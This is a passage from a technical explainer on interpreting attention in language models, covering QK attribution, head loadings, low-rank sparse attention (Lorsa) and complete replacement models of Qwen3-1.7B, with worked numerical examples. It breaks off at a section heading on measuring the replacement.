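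In *HeadVis*, a paper introducing a tool for browsing attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) do not count this as superposition because each head makes sense on its own. They still suspected that models spread some attention features over several heads, but had no confirmed example from a real language model.

A separate experiment tested whether what a model copies is tied to where it attends. Jermyn and colleagues alternated between training an SAE and a one-head MTC decoder, but let only the SAE's objective shape the features that the decoder moved. If moving information required no special features, this should have worked about as well as an ordinary one-head MTC. It performed somewhat better when very few features were active but comparably or substantially worse otherwise, and its features were much harder to interpret. The team concluded that what is copied and where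 the model attends are probably linked, so a replacement should learn them together.

Each MTC feature can write only one direction, so an induction behaviour that copies any of hundreds of words must be split across many features with the same pattern. Jermyn and colleagues looked for such groups by clustering the head-loading vectors. They had expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for induction, but cluster sizes followed a smooth power law. Attention behaviours may therefore range continuously from narrow to broad, with no natural size for a feature. Luger and colleagues see the splitting as a drawback, since copying may be easier to understand as a single behaviour.

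### Trying to learn the attention patterns

On the World War II question, an MTC could show which heads moved the "B" to the end of the prompt and which feature they moved, but not why those heads attended to option B, because the MTC inherits its attention patterns.

The team's attempt to fill this gap was a method called QK diagonalization. It takes the query and key vectors of an original head and passes them through separate encoders, giving query-side features u and key-side features v. Each query-side feature interacts only with its own partner on the key side, so the score is a single sum:

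$$\hat{s}_{qk} = \sum_i u_{q,i}\, v_{k,i}$$

The method applies softmax to these scores and trains the encoders to reproduce the original head's pattern. If this worked, each pair would give a readable reason for attending, such as "the current token is a surname, and the attended token followed the same surname earlier".

Jermyn and colleagues could read some pairs in this way, and found induction on surnames, on words for compass directions, and on syllables within words that start with C or K. But with these rank-1 features, they could not get the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. In almost every version, around a thousand induction features contributed nearly all of the effect, however many other features there were. When the features served several heads at once, these other features often cancelled out, half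 raising scores and half lowering them.

The team could not tell whether the training or the architecture was at fault, but suspected the architecture. A real attention head may compare many directions at once in a way that can't be reduced to a few one-dimensional comparisons. They then switched to features whose encoders are matrices.

### Explaining a score with feature pairs

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a method that leaves the original query and key weights in place and explains the scores they produce. It starts from SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer. These write the stream at a position as a sum of active features, a constant bias b and an error ε, and substituting both sums into the score gives

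$$s_{qk} = \Big(\sum_i z_{q,i} f_i + b + \varepsilon_q\Big)^{\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j z_{k,j} f_j + b + \varepsilon_k\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is the decoder vector of feature i. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term, $z_{q,i}\, z_{k,j}\, f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$, for every pair of active features, plus terms that involve the bias or an error. All the terms together add up exactly to the attention score. This is QK attribution, and it is the same expansion that Ge and colleagues applied to the "WebM" example, with the bias and error terms written out. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single score, so the researcher sorts them by size and reads the largest.

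On the World War II question, the heads that carried the "B" information had a large term pairing a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question with "correct answer" features on option B. The query-side bias also interacted with the "correct answer" features. The heads therefore always favor correct answers, and do so more strongly when a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them into A or C, and report that the interventions support the mechanism. QK attribution supplies the step that the frozen graph left out. Luger and colleagues found that one of these heads has a broader role on ordinary text, where it helps Haiku repeat earlier content by finding the item the model is about to mention.

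Induction is a cleaner check because there is a clear prediction to test. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah says that induction heads in general make the comparison from the "WebM" example, between a feature X at the query and "the previous token was X" at the key. Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". The attention scores contained the predicted pair, "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'". They also contained a second pair, which matched names of aunts and uncles at both positions and interacted little with the first. Even this simple case needs at least two separate comparisons, which fits the trouble the team had with rank-1 features.

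The researchers also intervened on features in the QK circuit alone. In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Haiku then stopped copying "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. Later heads probably made up for those that no longer attended, which would explain why the researchers had to change so many. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

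### What the scores do not explain

The softmax converts attention scores into attention weights, so the weight on one position also depends on the scores at the others. Suppose a head gives option B a score of 4 and options A and C a score of 1 each. Considering just these three positions, B gets 91% of the attention. If A's score rises to 4, B's share drops to 49%, although every term in the expansion of B's score is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can also expand the scores at the other positions, including the negative terms, but a person has to decide which of them to inspect.

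*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies softmax to the scores between features, dividing each query feature's attention among all possible key features. This ranks the key features using only the trained weights. In a real text, however, attention applies softmax across positions, each of which has many active features.

An explanation of one score may also fail to generalise. Haiku splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second token to the first. QK attributions on individual examples paired a feature for "1" with one for the three-digit ending, as expected. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had revealed this cutoff.

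Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, explain attention scores without any trained features. They choose a property and collect pairs of query and key vectors that match in that property and pairs that do not. They then average the products $q k^\top$ over the matching pairs and subtract the average over the non-matching pairs, which isolates the directions the head uses to compare the property. In small heads trained on artificial data, this recovered the true number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for everything it had to compare. A person must name the property in advance, so the method is better suited to confirming a suspected reason for a score than to finding an unexpected one.

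### Head loadings and the number of paths

QK attribution explains any score, but a model has a great many heads and pairs of positions, so the researcher has to know which scores mattered. Kamath and colleagues find them by calculating how much each head contributed to an edge in the attribution graph, a quantity they call the head loading. (An MTC's head-loading vector is a set of learned weights, while these loadings are measurements on one prompt.) For a source feature s at position $p_s$ and a target feature t one layer later at position $p_t$, the loading of head h is

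$$a_s\, a_t \left(f_t^\top\, W_{OV}^{h}\, f_s\right) A^{h}_{p_t p_s}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations and $f_s$ and $f_t$ the features' decoder vectors. Adding this up over the heads in the layer gives the part of the edge that runs through attention.

The loadings can hold information that the features do not. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, important edges start from fairly generic noun features and banana features on the word "banana", which don't explain why the answers differ. The edges are carried by different heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads when the colour is right and discordance heads when it is wrong. QK attribution showed that a match between "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "red"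 does the opposite. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The formula works only if the edge crosses a single attention layer. In a transcoder graph, the source may be many layers below the target, and the signal can go through a head or stay in the residual stream at each layer in between. With 16 heads per layer there are 17 options at each step. Over five layers that makes

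$$17^5 = 1{,}419{,}857$$

possible paths, and a sixth layer would bring the number to about 24 million. This counts only sequences of heads. Each head can also pick up the signal at one position and deliver it to another, which multiplies the routes again. The total over all paths is easy to compute, because one backward pass adds them up without listing them. Dividing that total among the paths is the hard part, and cross-layer transcoders don't make it easier.

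Another way to reduce the problem is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo to use as few attention links as possible while still predicting nearly as well. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. As a result, far fewer heads contribute to each edge in a transcoder graph, and the researchers could identify the ones responsible. However, the graph describes the fine-tuned model, and the original may compute the same answer differently.

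### The choice of residual-stream SAEs

Kamath and colleagues did not want to alter the model, so they needed nodes at every layer to keep edges from passing through two attention layers in a row. They tried three ways to add these nodes. MTCs move each feature through a mixture of heads in one layer. SAEs on attention outputs add a node at each point where attention writes to the residual stream. SAEs on the residual stream describe everything in the stream at each layer, and edges run only between adjacent layers. With any of these methods, an edge can still involve several heads, but only from the same layer, so a model with 16 heads per layer has 16 loadings to compute per edge instead of millions.

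Anthropic chose residual-stream SAEs. With both multi-token transcoders (MTCs) and attention-output SAEs, error accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

Kamath and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how much worse the MTC graphs were, or whether better-trained MTCs would have changed the decision. The chosen method also left errors. On the World War II question, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens that would have shown how Haiku computed the "correct answer" features.

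With this choice, attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear. An edge between adjacent layers has three parts, which run through attention, the residual stream and the MLP. The first two are exact once the attention patterns are frozen. For the MLP part, the method uses a gradient, which describes only very small changes around the activations on this prompt. For example, a neuron might output its input when positive and zero otherwise. If its input is 0.1, the gradient predicts that lowering the input by 0.5 will lower the output by 0.5, but the output can fall only by 0.1, to zero. With the SAEs, the weight of a direct connection between two features can change from prompt to prompt, whereas in a transcoder graph it is the same for every text. Kamath and colleagues warn that the attributions with SAEs may be uninterpretable or highly local.

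This choice also means giving up the replacement model. Kamath and colleagues use an SAE's encoder only to find which features are active, and leave it out of their graphs. Haiku's own attention layers and MLPs do all the computation, and the features only describe the results. Anthropic could therefore explain attention patterns that it had to take as given with MTCs, but it no longer had a sparse model to run and compare with the original.

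Gurnee and colleagues built their line-breaking graph from 10 million weakly causal features, and Luger and colleagues used the same features for QK attributions in May 2026. At that point, the team still did not know how to replace an attention layer the way transcoders replace an MLP. They suspected that no sum of heads with rank-1 QK and OV circuits could approximate every real head well. If so, a faithful replacement would need units that compare several directions at once.

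## Low-rank sparse attention as the attention half of a replacement

Each unit in low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) compares many directions at once to determine where to attend, but reads only one number from each position and writes along only one direction. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* and trained it on every attention layer of the open models Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. They call the units heads. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) call them Lorsa features in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, to match the features of a transcoder.

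### The layer step by step

A Lorsa layer takes the same input as the attention layer it replaces. Each feature i belongs to a group g whose members share query and key weights. For a token at position q and a source at position k, the group computes a score, and softmax turns the scores into a pattern:

$$s^{g}_{qk} = \frac{(W^{g}_{Q}\, x_q)^\top (W^{g}_{K}\, x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{QK}}}, \qquad A^{g}_{qk} = \frac{\exp(s^{g}_{qk})}{\sum_{k' \le q} \exp(s^{g}_{qk'})}$$

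where $d_{QK}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Each feature also has a value vector $w_{V,i}$ of its own, which reduces the stream at a source position to a single number. The feature's activation is the sum of these numbers, weighted by the pattern:

$$z_{q,i} = \sum_{k \le q} A^{g}_{qk}\, (w_{V,i}^\top x_k)$$

At each position, the layer keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Every remaining feature writes along its output vector $w_{O,i}$, and the sum replaces the attention output:

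$$\widehat{attn}_q = \sum_{i \,\in\, TopK(q)} z_{q,i}\, w_{O,i}$$

The output vectors have length 1, so the activation alone measures how much a feature writes.

Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original layer's output. Anthropic's wide replacement layer needed a penalty to encourage simpler heads, whereas Lorsa fixes each OV circuit at rank 1 and gets its sparsity from the limit K. He et al. trained on 800 million tokens per model. Training requires whole sequences because an activation depends on earlier positions, and this takes more memory than ordinary SAE training, according to *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation for OpenMOSS's training library.

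### A feature on three tokens

One feature in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you". It attends from a token such as "thank" to an earlier "you" that followed the same token, and it promotes "you" as the next word. Suppose the text so far is "thank you thank". With invented numbers, the feature's activation at the last token might come about as follows:

| Source token | Score | Pattern weight | Value | Contribution |
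|---|---|---|---|---|
| thank (first) | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |
| you | 2 | 0.665 | 4 | 2.66 |
| thank (current) | 1 | 0.245 | −2 | −0.49 |

The exponentials of the three scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives the pattern weights. Multiplying each weight by the value at that position gives the contributions, which add up to an activation of 2.26. (The two "thank" tokens have different values because earlier layers have added different information to their streams.)

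The last column is the z-pattern, which shows how much each source token contributed to the activation. These contributions can be negative, unlike the weights in an attention pattern. A token can also receive a lot of attention and contribute nothing if its value is zero.

Whether the feature adds anything to the stream depends on the other features. It adds 2.26 times its output vector if the K-th largest activation at this position is 2, but nothing if the K-th largest is 2.5.

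The values are linear in the residual stream, so each token's contribution can be split further among earlier features. If an earlier "current token is 'you'" feature supplies 3 of the 4 units of value on the second token, it supplies 0.665 × 3, or about 2, of the activation. A Lorsa feature can therefore be a node in an attribution graph with frozen patterns. Explaining the pattern itself still requires QK attribution, but each Lorsa feature has only one pattern to explain. By contrast, the activation of an attention-output SAE feature can combine contributions from all the original heads, each with its own pattern.

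### Why features share their patterns

Giving every feature its own query and key weights would make the layer very large. In Pythia-160M, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head's queries and keys have 64. A feature with its own weights of that size would need 2 × 768 × 64 parameters for queries and keys and 2 × 768 for its value and output vectors, about 100,000 in total. He et al. use 6,144 features per layer, so one layer would have about 613 million parameters, almost four times as many as the whole model.

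Each group of 64 features therefore shares one set of query and key weights. This reduces the average to 4 × 768 parameters per feature and the layer's total to about 19 million, eight times as many as in the original attention layer. Each position has 64 active features. For Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 32,768 features in 256 groups, with 128 features active per position.

One-dimensional queries and keys without sharing would be easier to interpret and need the same number of parameters, but reconstruction became much worse when He et al. reduced the dimension below the original heads' 64 at a fixed parameter budget. This agrees with Anthropic's trouble with rank-1 comparisons. Reconstruction also became much worse when there were fewer groups than original heads.

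The drawback of sharing is that a group of 64 features is almost the same as an ordinary attention head with a sparsity rule applied to its outputs. Features in a group often have related but distinct functions, and in some groups they have no clear relation. He and colleagues acknowledge that this raises doubts about whether one can understand the features independently. OpenMOSS's example settings for a layer of Qwen3-1.7B take sharing much further, with 65,536 features sharing 16 patterns, or 4,096 features per pattern.

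He and colleagues tested whether Lorsa merely reuses the original model's attention patterns by comparing three ways of setting its query and key weights. Training them from random values left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained, training them from the original model's weights left 11.2%, and keeping the original weights fixed left 12.4%. The researchers conclude that Lorsa learns something the original weights lack. But learning the weights explains only about one percentage point more of the variance, so on these figures the main reason to learn new patterns is to have a replacement that computes its own attention.

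### What the features compute

Lorsa features reproduce many behaviours already found in ordinary attention heads, usually in narrower form. Pythia-160M has separate induction features for last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Other features predict the next item in a sequence, suppress repeating a name, or attend only to the first token. In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report induction features that match characters instead of whole tokens.

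In Llama-3.1-8B, several crude arithmetic features can combine into a precise answer. On the prompt "36+62=", six features move information about the two numbers to the last position. For the first number, one feature responds to values from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 satisfies all three. For the second number, one feature responds to values from 55 to 99, another to values from 38 to 63, and a third to numbers ending in 2, which leaves only 62.

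The "you" feature draws almost equally on two of the original heads, both induction heads. To see how common this is, He and colleagues counted the original heads needed to account for 90% of each Lorsa feature in Pythia-160M. About half the features need one head, a quarter need two, and the remaining quarter need three or more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure, with only about a quarter of features spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into simpler components and similarly finds that those in attention layers usually span several heads. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that the spreading is a by-product of Lorsa's training. Like Anthropic's evidence from multi-token transcoders, however, it does not by itself establish attention superposition.

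He et al. also compared the readability of Lorsa's features with that of features from attention-output SAEs of the same size. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o eight texts on which a feature was highly active and asked for an explanation. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on four more such texts and four random ones. A second version of the test used z-patterns for Lorsa and a matching breakdown by source token for the SAEs. Running both versions on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M gave 24 comparisons, each with about 100 features per method. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

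Lorsa features seem about as readable as SAE features, although scores for both fell in deeper layers. The test evaluates each feature separately. He et al. also looked for pairs in which a feature in one layer helps determine where a feature in a later layer attends, as in the two-step induction circuit. Early attempts failed, but they did recover an induction circuit from a two-layer toy model by combining Lorsa with transcoders.

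### Errors shared with SAEs

Lorsa's reconstruction improves with more parameters or more active features, much as an SAE's does. He and colleagues measured this at layer 3 of Pythia-160M, where Lorsa had a larger error than an SAE with the same number of parameters and active features. The SAE has the easier task because its input is the vector it has to reconstruct, while Lorsa has to compute the attention output from the attention layer's input.

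Lorsa's error was also generally higher than the SAE's across the layers of both models, but the two methods tended to have high error in the same layers. On individual tokens in layers 2, 6 and 10 of Pythia-160M, the two errors were correlated in both size and direction. The SAE does not compute attention patterns, so bad patterns cannot explain its error. He et al. suggest that both methods miss something that sparse features represent badly, such as very rare features or structure that is dense or nonlinear.

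Lorsa starts with somewhat larger errors than the attention-output SAEs that Anthropic gave up, which is a concern for anyone building a full replacement.

### Dead features and low-dimensional attention outputs

Most of the Lorsa features in the 2025 experiments never became active, despite a search for better training settings. Attention-output SAEs had the same problem, while well-configured SAEs on MLP outputs or the residual stream usually have few dead features. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) traced the difference to the shape of the data.

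They collected 10 million activation vectors from one place in a model and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank summarises how many directions the vectors really use:

$$erank = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank of a set of vectors is 4 if they vary equally along four directions and not at all along the others, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. Attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 39% of the directions in the attention output was enough to recover 99% of the prediction quality lost by deleting that output. MLP outputs needed 95% of their directions for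 the same recovery.

Attention outputs had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every model Wang and colleagues tested, but not always a lower one than the residual stream. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the attention output had an effective rank of 1,122, while the residual stream's was 990. Much of the reduction in the attention output's rank comes from the matrix that maps the heads' outputs into the residual stream, because it shrinks some directions far more than others.

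A feature that starts in a random direction lies partly in directions where attention outputs hardly vary. Its activation is therefore likely to be weak, so it rarely enters the top K, and only features in the top K receive a training signal from the reconstruction error. The measured rates of dead features fit this account fairly well. With 32,768 features and 32 active per token, 90% of the features in an SAE on the layer-7 attention output of Llama-3.1-8B were dead, compared with 7% for the residual stream at that layer. But effective rank cannot be the only cause. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet under the same settings 46% of features were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. Wang and colleagues do not determine the causal mechanism.

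Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, starts features in directions that the data uses. For an SAE, it finds the leading singular directions, projects the random decoder vectors onto them, and copies the result into the encoder:

$$W_{dec} \leftarrow V V^\top W_{dec}, \qquad W_{enc} = W_{dec}^\top$$

where the columns of V are the chosen directions, 768 out of 4,096 in most of the Llama experiments. Training can still move the features elsewhere. Random subspaces of the same size made training worse, which is good evidence that the choice of directions matters.

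In an SAE with 32,768 features and 50 active per token, the method reduced the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4. The normalised error fell by only about 5%, from 0.334 to 0.317, so dead features account for little of these SAEs' reconstruction error. An older remedy, an extra loss term that trains inactive features, left 55 dead features and an error of 0.322. The paper's most striking result, a drop from 87% dead features to under 1%, comes from an SAE with a million features and also required an optimiser that updates only active features.

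For Lorsa, the method assigns each group of features to one of the original heads and copies that head's query and key weights. It places the value vectors in the directions the head reads from, then passes each through the head's OV circuit to get the matching output vector. Wang and colleagues tested this on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 features. The method sharply reduced the number of dead features and gave lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity than either random initialisation or the extra loss term. They plot these results but don't give exact numbers.

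This test combines two changes, because the features start in better directions and the attention patterns start as copies of the originals. The earlier comparison by He and colleagues suggests that the copied patterns contribute little to the lower error, since starting from the original query and key weights reduced unexplained variance by only 0.1 percentage points. OpenMOSS now recommends both initializations for training Lorsa. A layer trained this way starts as the original heads cut into one-dimensional pieces, so it may learn fewer features that are spread over several heads. That would matter to anyone using Lorsa to study attention superposition.

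## Complete replacement models of Qwen3-1.7B

OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models (CRMs) in its February 2026 report *Bridging the Attention Gap*. A CRM replaces every attention layer with a Lorsa layer and every MLP with a transcoder. The purpose is to "fully sparsify language models", according to *Llamascopium*, the overview page for OpenMOSS's training library.

He and colleagues had already tried the combination on the two-layer model in which they found an induction circuit. That model was too weak to do much else, and they expected a larger one to show more surprising behaviours.

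The larger model is Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page lists the trained layers as Llama Scope 2, released in April 2026. Llama Scope 2 is named after an earlier OpenMOSS collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, although Qwen3 is not a Llama model. Anyone can now generate a CRM graph for a prompt on Neuronpedia.

### The layers of the replacement

Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. Leaving out normalisation, one layer of the CRM at token position q computes

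$$x_{mid,q} = x_q + Lorsa(x_1, \ldots, x_q), \qquad x_{next,q} = x_{mid,q} + TC(x_{mid,q})$$

The Lorsa layer reads the stream at every position up to q and writes to position q. The transcoder then reads the updated stream only at q and writes back to q. Only the embedding, the normalisation steps and the final step that turns the stream into logits remain from the original model.

Neuronpedia's page for the Lorsa layer at layer 24, *24-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, lists the layer's settings as 8x and k64. According to OpenMOSS's *Models*, the library's reference page, the 8 multiplies the width of the stream, so the layer has 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 features, a quarter of the number in the library's example settings for the same model. The k64 setting is the number of features that stay active. The plain top-k rule keeps exactly 64 at every position, and a batch version keeps an average of 64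 per position.

The transcoders probably have the same settings as Lorsa, since the file path for layer 24 lists both under 8x and k64. If so, each transcoder has 2.7 features for each of the 6,144 neurons in the MLP it replaces. Each transcoder or Lorsa feature has one vector to read with and one to write with. Over 28 layers, these vectors would add up to about 3.8 billion weights, not counting Lorsa's query and key weights. The sparse layers would then be more than twice the size of the original model, although only a small part of them is active on any token.

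The library trains each dictionary with its own reconstruction loss. If OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope 2 this way, it trained each Lorsa layer and transcoder separately on the original model's activations. A Lorsa layer at layer 20 would then not have been trained on inputs containing errors from the 19 layers before it. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 suggests that fine-tuning all the layers together could bring the CRM's predictions closer to Qwen's, though it might make the graphs worse.

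During training, the library by default rescales inputs and targets so that their average length is the square root of the stream's width, about 45 for Qwen3-1.7B. It uses one fixed factor for each place in the model rather than one per token, which keeps the step from stream to feature linear. After training, the library can fold these factors into the weights so that feature activations have the original model's scale. This matters for a CRM because its graph compares features from 56 separately scaled dictionaries.

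Matching the original model exactly on one prompt requires two error vectors per layer at each position, one for attention and one for the MLP. This gives 56 error vectors per position, compared with 28 in an MLP-only graph of the same model.

### Edges between features

Neuronpedia draws Lorsa features as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Clicking a triangle opens a page with the feature's top examples and its z-patterns.

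In a CRM, a signal can move from one token to another only through a Lorsa feature (or through an attention error, which the graph cannot trace). This makes the edges simpler than those of an MLP-only graph. Suppose the Lorsa patterns stay fixed at their values on the prompt. The definitions of the two layers then give two kinds of edge from a source feature s with activation $a_s$ at position k. If the target t is a later transcoder feature, it must be at the same position, and the edge is

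$$e_{s \to t} = a_s \, (f_{dec,s} \cdot f_{enc,t})$$

If t is a later Lorsa feature at position q, the edge includes the weight that its group's pattern gives to position k:

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s \, A^{g}_{qk} \, (f_{dec,s} \cdot w_{V,t})$$

Here $f_{dec,s}$ is the vector that feature s writes, whatever its type, and $w_{V,t}$ is the value vector that t reads with. Both formulas omit the normalisation denominators, which are also constant for a given prompt.

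Neither formula has a sum over routes, because each sequence of attention steps that an MLP-only edge would include appears in a CRM as a separate path through Lorsa nodes. Edges into the output logits are also simpler, because they can only come from features at the last position. In an MLP-only graph, a feature on an early token can connect directly to a logit through the frozen heads.

The incoming edges, together with errors and biases, add up to the target's value before the top-k rule, but they do not explain why the target was kept. By default, the library ranks features by activation times the length of the vector they write, so a feature with activation 2 and length 3 ranks above one with activation 4 and length 1. An intervention that strengthens one feature can push another out of the top 64 without changing any of the second feature's incoming edges.

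### Whether edges include effects on the attention pattern

The formulas above hold attention patterns fixed. Neuronpedia's page does not state whether its edges are also computed this way, but they most likely are, judging from the tool's layout and the team's earlier methods. For each Lorsa node, the tool provides a separate list, called QK tracing, to explain why the feature attends from one position to another. In its GPT-2 and two-layer systems, OpenMOSS also analyzed attention patterns separately from feature contributions.

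There is also a mathematical reason to separate them. With the patterns fixed, the edges are exact, but effects that run through a pattern are not linear. Let $v_k$ be the value at source position k and $z_q$ the feature's activation before the top-k rule. A small change in the score for position k changes the activation at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z_q}{\partial s_{qk}} = A_{qk}\,(v_k - z_q)$$

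Since the weights add up to 1, attending more to one position means attending less to the others. A higher score therefore raises the activation only if the value at that position is above the current weighted average.

In the "thank you thank" example, "you" had a weight of 0.665 and a value of 4, and the activation was 2.26. Raising the score of "you" by 0.1 increases the activation by 0.114, close to the formula's prediction of 0.116. Raising it by 2 increases the activation by only 1.41, not the predicted 2.31, because the weight on "you" cannot go above 1. If edges included these effects of score changes, they would be reliable only for small changes, and the edges into a node would no longer add up to its value.

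Because the attention patterns are fixed, pruning can remove important features from the graph. The usual algorithm measures a node's influence through its edges, so a feature that matters only because it directs a later feature's attention can have almost no measured influence, even if it determined the answer. The "correct answer" features on the World War II question may be an example. The QK tracing lists could still include such a feature, so a reader of a CRM graph should check them before concluding that a missing feature was unimportant.

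The graphs will usually need to be pruned early. Hanna and Ameisen limited their MLP-only graphs to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. With 64 active features per token in each of 28 layers, Lorsa features alone exceed that number on a five-token prompt.

### QK tracing

QK tracing lists two kinds of contributor to a Lorsa feature's attention, which Neuronpedia calls pairwise and marginal. A pairwise contributor is a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, as in Anthropic's QK attribution. Neuronpedia does not define a marginal contributor, but the term would usually mean a single feature, with its contribution summed over all the features it pairs with at the other position.

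The two lists can differ a great deal. Suppose that a Lorsa feature attends from the last word of a prompt to the name of a city, and that two query features and three key features produce the score. With invented numbers, the pairs might contribute as follows:

| Query feature | Key: Texas | Key: city | Key: capitalised word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capital city comes next | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
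| End of a clause | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The "city" feature is in the two largest pairs, but they nearly cancel, and its total is only 0.1. The "Texas" feature has the largest total on the key side but is in neither pair. A reader who saw only the list of pairs would overrate "city", but the totals alone don't show that its contributions with the two query features have opposite signs.

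Some contributions to a score have no effect on attention. If a query feature interacts with a part of the residual stream that is the same at every key position, it raises all the scores by the same amount (apart from any effect of rotary embeddings), which leaves the softmax output unchanged. A feature could therefore have a high total contribution to the score at one position without helping to explain why the Lorsa feature attended there and not elsewhere.

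The CRM can use its own features for this analysis. Researchers can substitute the embedding, the outputs of earlier Lorsa and transcoder features, and the errors into the score. Kamath and colleagues needed separate residual-stream SAEs to get such terms. Because the contributing features in a CRM are also nodes in the graph, a researcher who finds one can then trace where it came from. However, the list of candidates is much longer, since features from every earlier layer can contribute.

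Features in a Lorsa group share query and key weights, so the contributors to an attention score are the same for all of them. Only the value each feature reads at the source differs. QK tracing can therefore explain why the group attended to a word, but readers need the z-pattern and the incoming edges to see what a single feature read from it.

The explanation also applies to Lorsa's attention pattern, which may not match that of any head in Qwen. If Lorsa attends to the wrong token and writes the wrong vector, the attention error corrects the output on that prompt, and the graph still reproduces Qwen's answer exactly. But the attention error does not correct the pattern, so QK tracing would accurately explain the wrong pattern. One could check for this by removing a listed feature from the key side of Qwen's own heads and seeing whether they stop attending to that token. Kamath and colleagues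 ran interventions of this kind on Haiku.

### From Dallas to Austin

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) illustrates the new tool with a familiar circuit-tracing example, a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas (Austin). In Anthropic's MLP-only account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers it, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

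The account explains how the model gets from a city to a state to a capital. But the model produces the answer at the final "is", which comes after "Dallas", so some attention head must carry information from "Dallas" to "is". The MLP-only graph includes that transfer in an edge, without a node for it. In a CRM graph, the transfer must go through at least one triangle at the final position.

Suppose a Texas feature on the word "Dallas" has an activation of 5. A Lorsa feature at "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.6, and the dot product between its value vector and the Texas feature's vector is 0.4. The edge from the Texas feature to the Lorsa feature is then 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2. If other features add 0.3, the Lorsa feature's activation is 1.5. If the dot product between its output vector and the encoder of an "Austin" feature is 0.8, the Lorsa feature contributes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to the "Austin"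 feature, of which 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 comes from the Texas feature.

A second Lorsa feature, in a later layer, might carry another 0.5 from the same Texas feature. If the original heads moved the same amounts, an MLP-only graph would have one edge of 1.46 from Texas to Austin. The CRM graph would have two paths, each showing the layer where the transfer happened and why that Lorsa feature attended to "Dallas". One might attend to any place name, and the other to US state names or things associated with them.

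The route taken by "capital" is less obvious. The word comes before "Dallas", so attention could move its information directly to "is", or first to "Dallas" and later to "is" along with the state. If no transcoder feature comes in between, an MLP-only edge from a "capital" feature to an "Austin" feature sums both routes. In a CRM, the direct route has one triangle, and the route through "Dallas" has at least two, at different positions.

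Comparing a CRM graph of Qwen with Anthropic's graph of Haiku would not isolate the effect of adding Lorsa, because the models also differ. A better comparison would graph Qwen3-1.7B with and without Lorsa, using the same transcoders. If the MLP-only graph already showed the correct route and why the model attends to "Dallas", the Lorsa nodes would add little, much as Jermyn and colleagues found with attention-output SAEs.

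### Measuring the replacement

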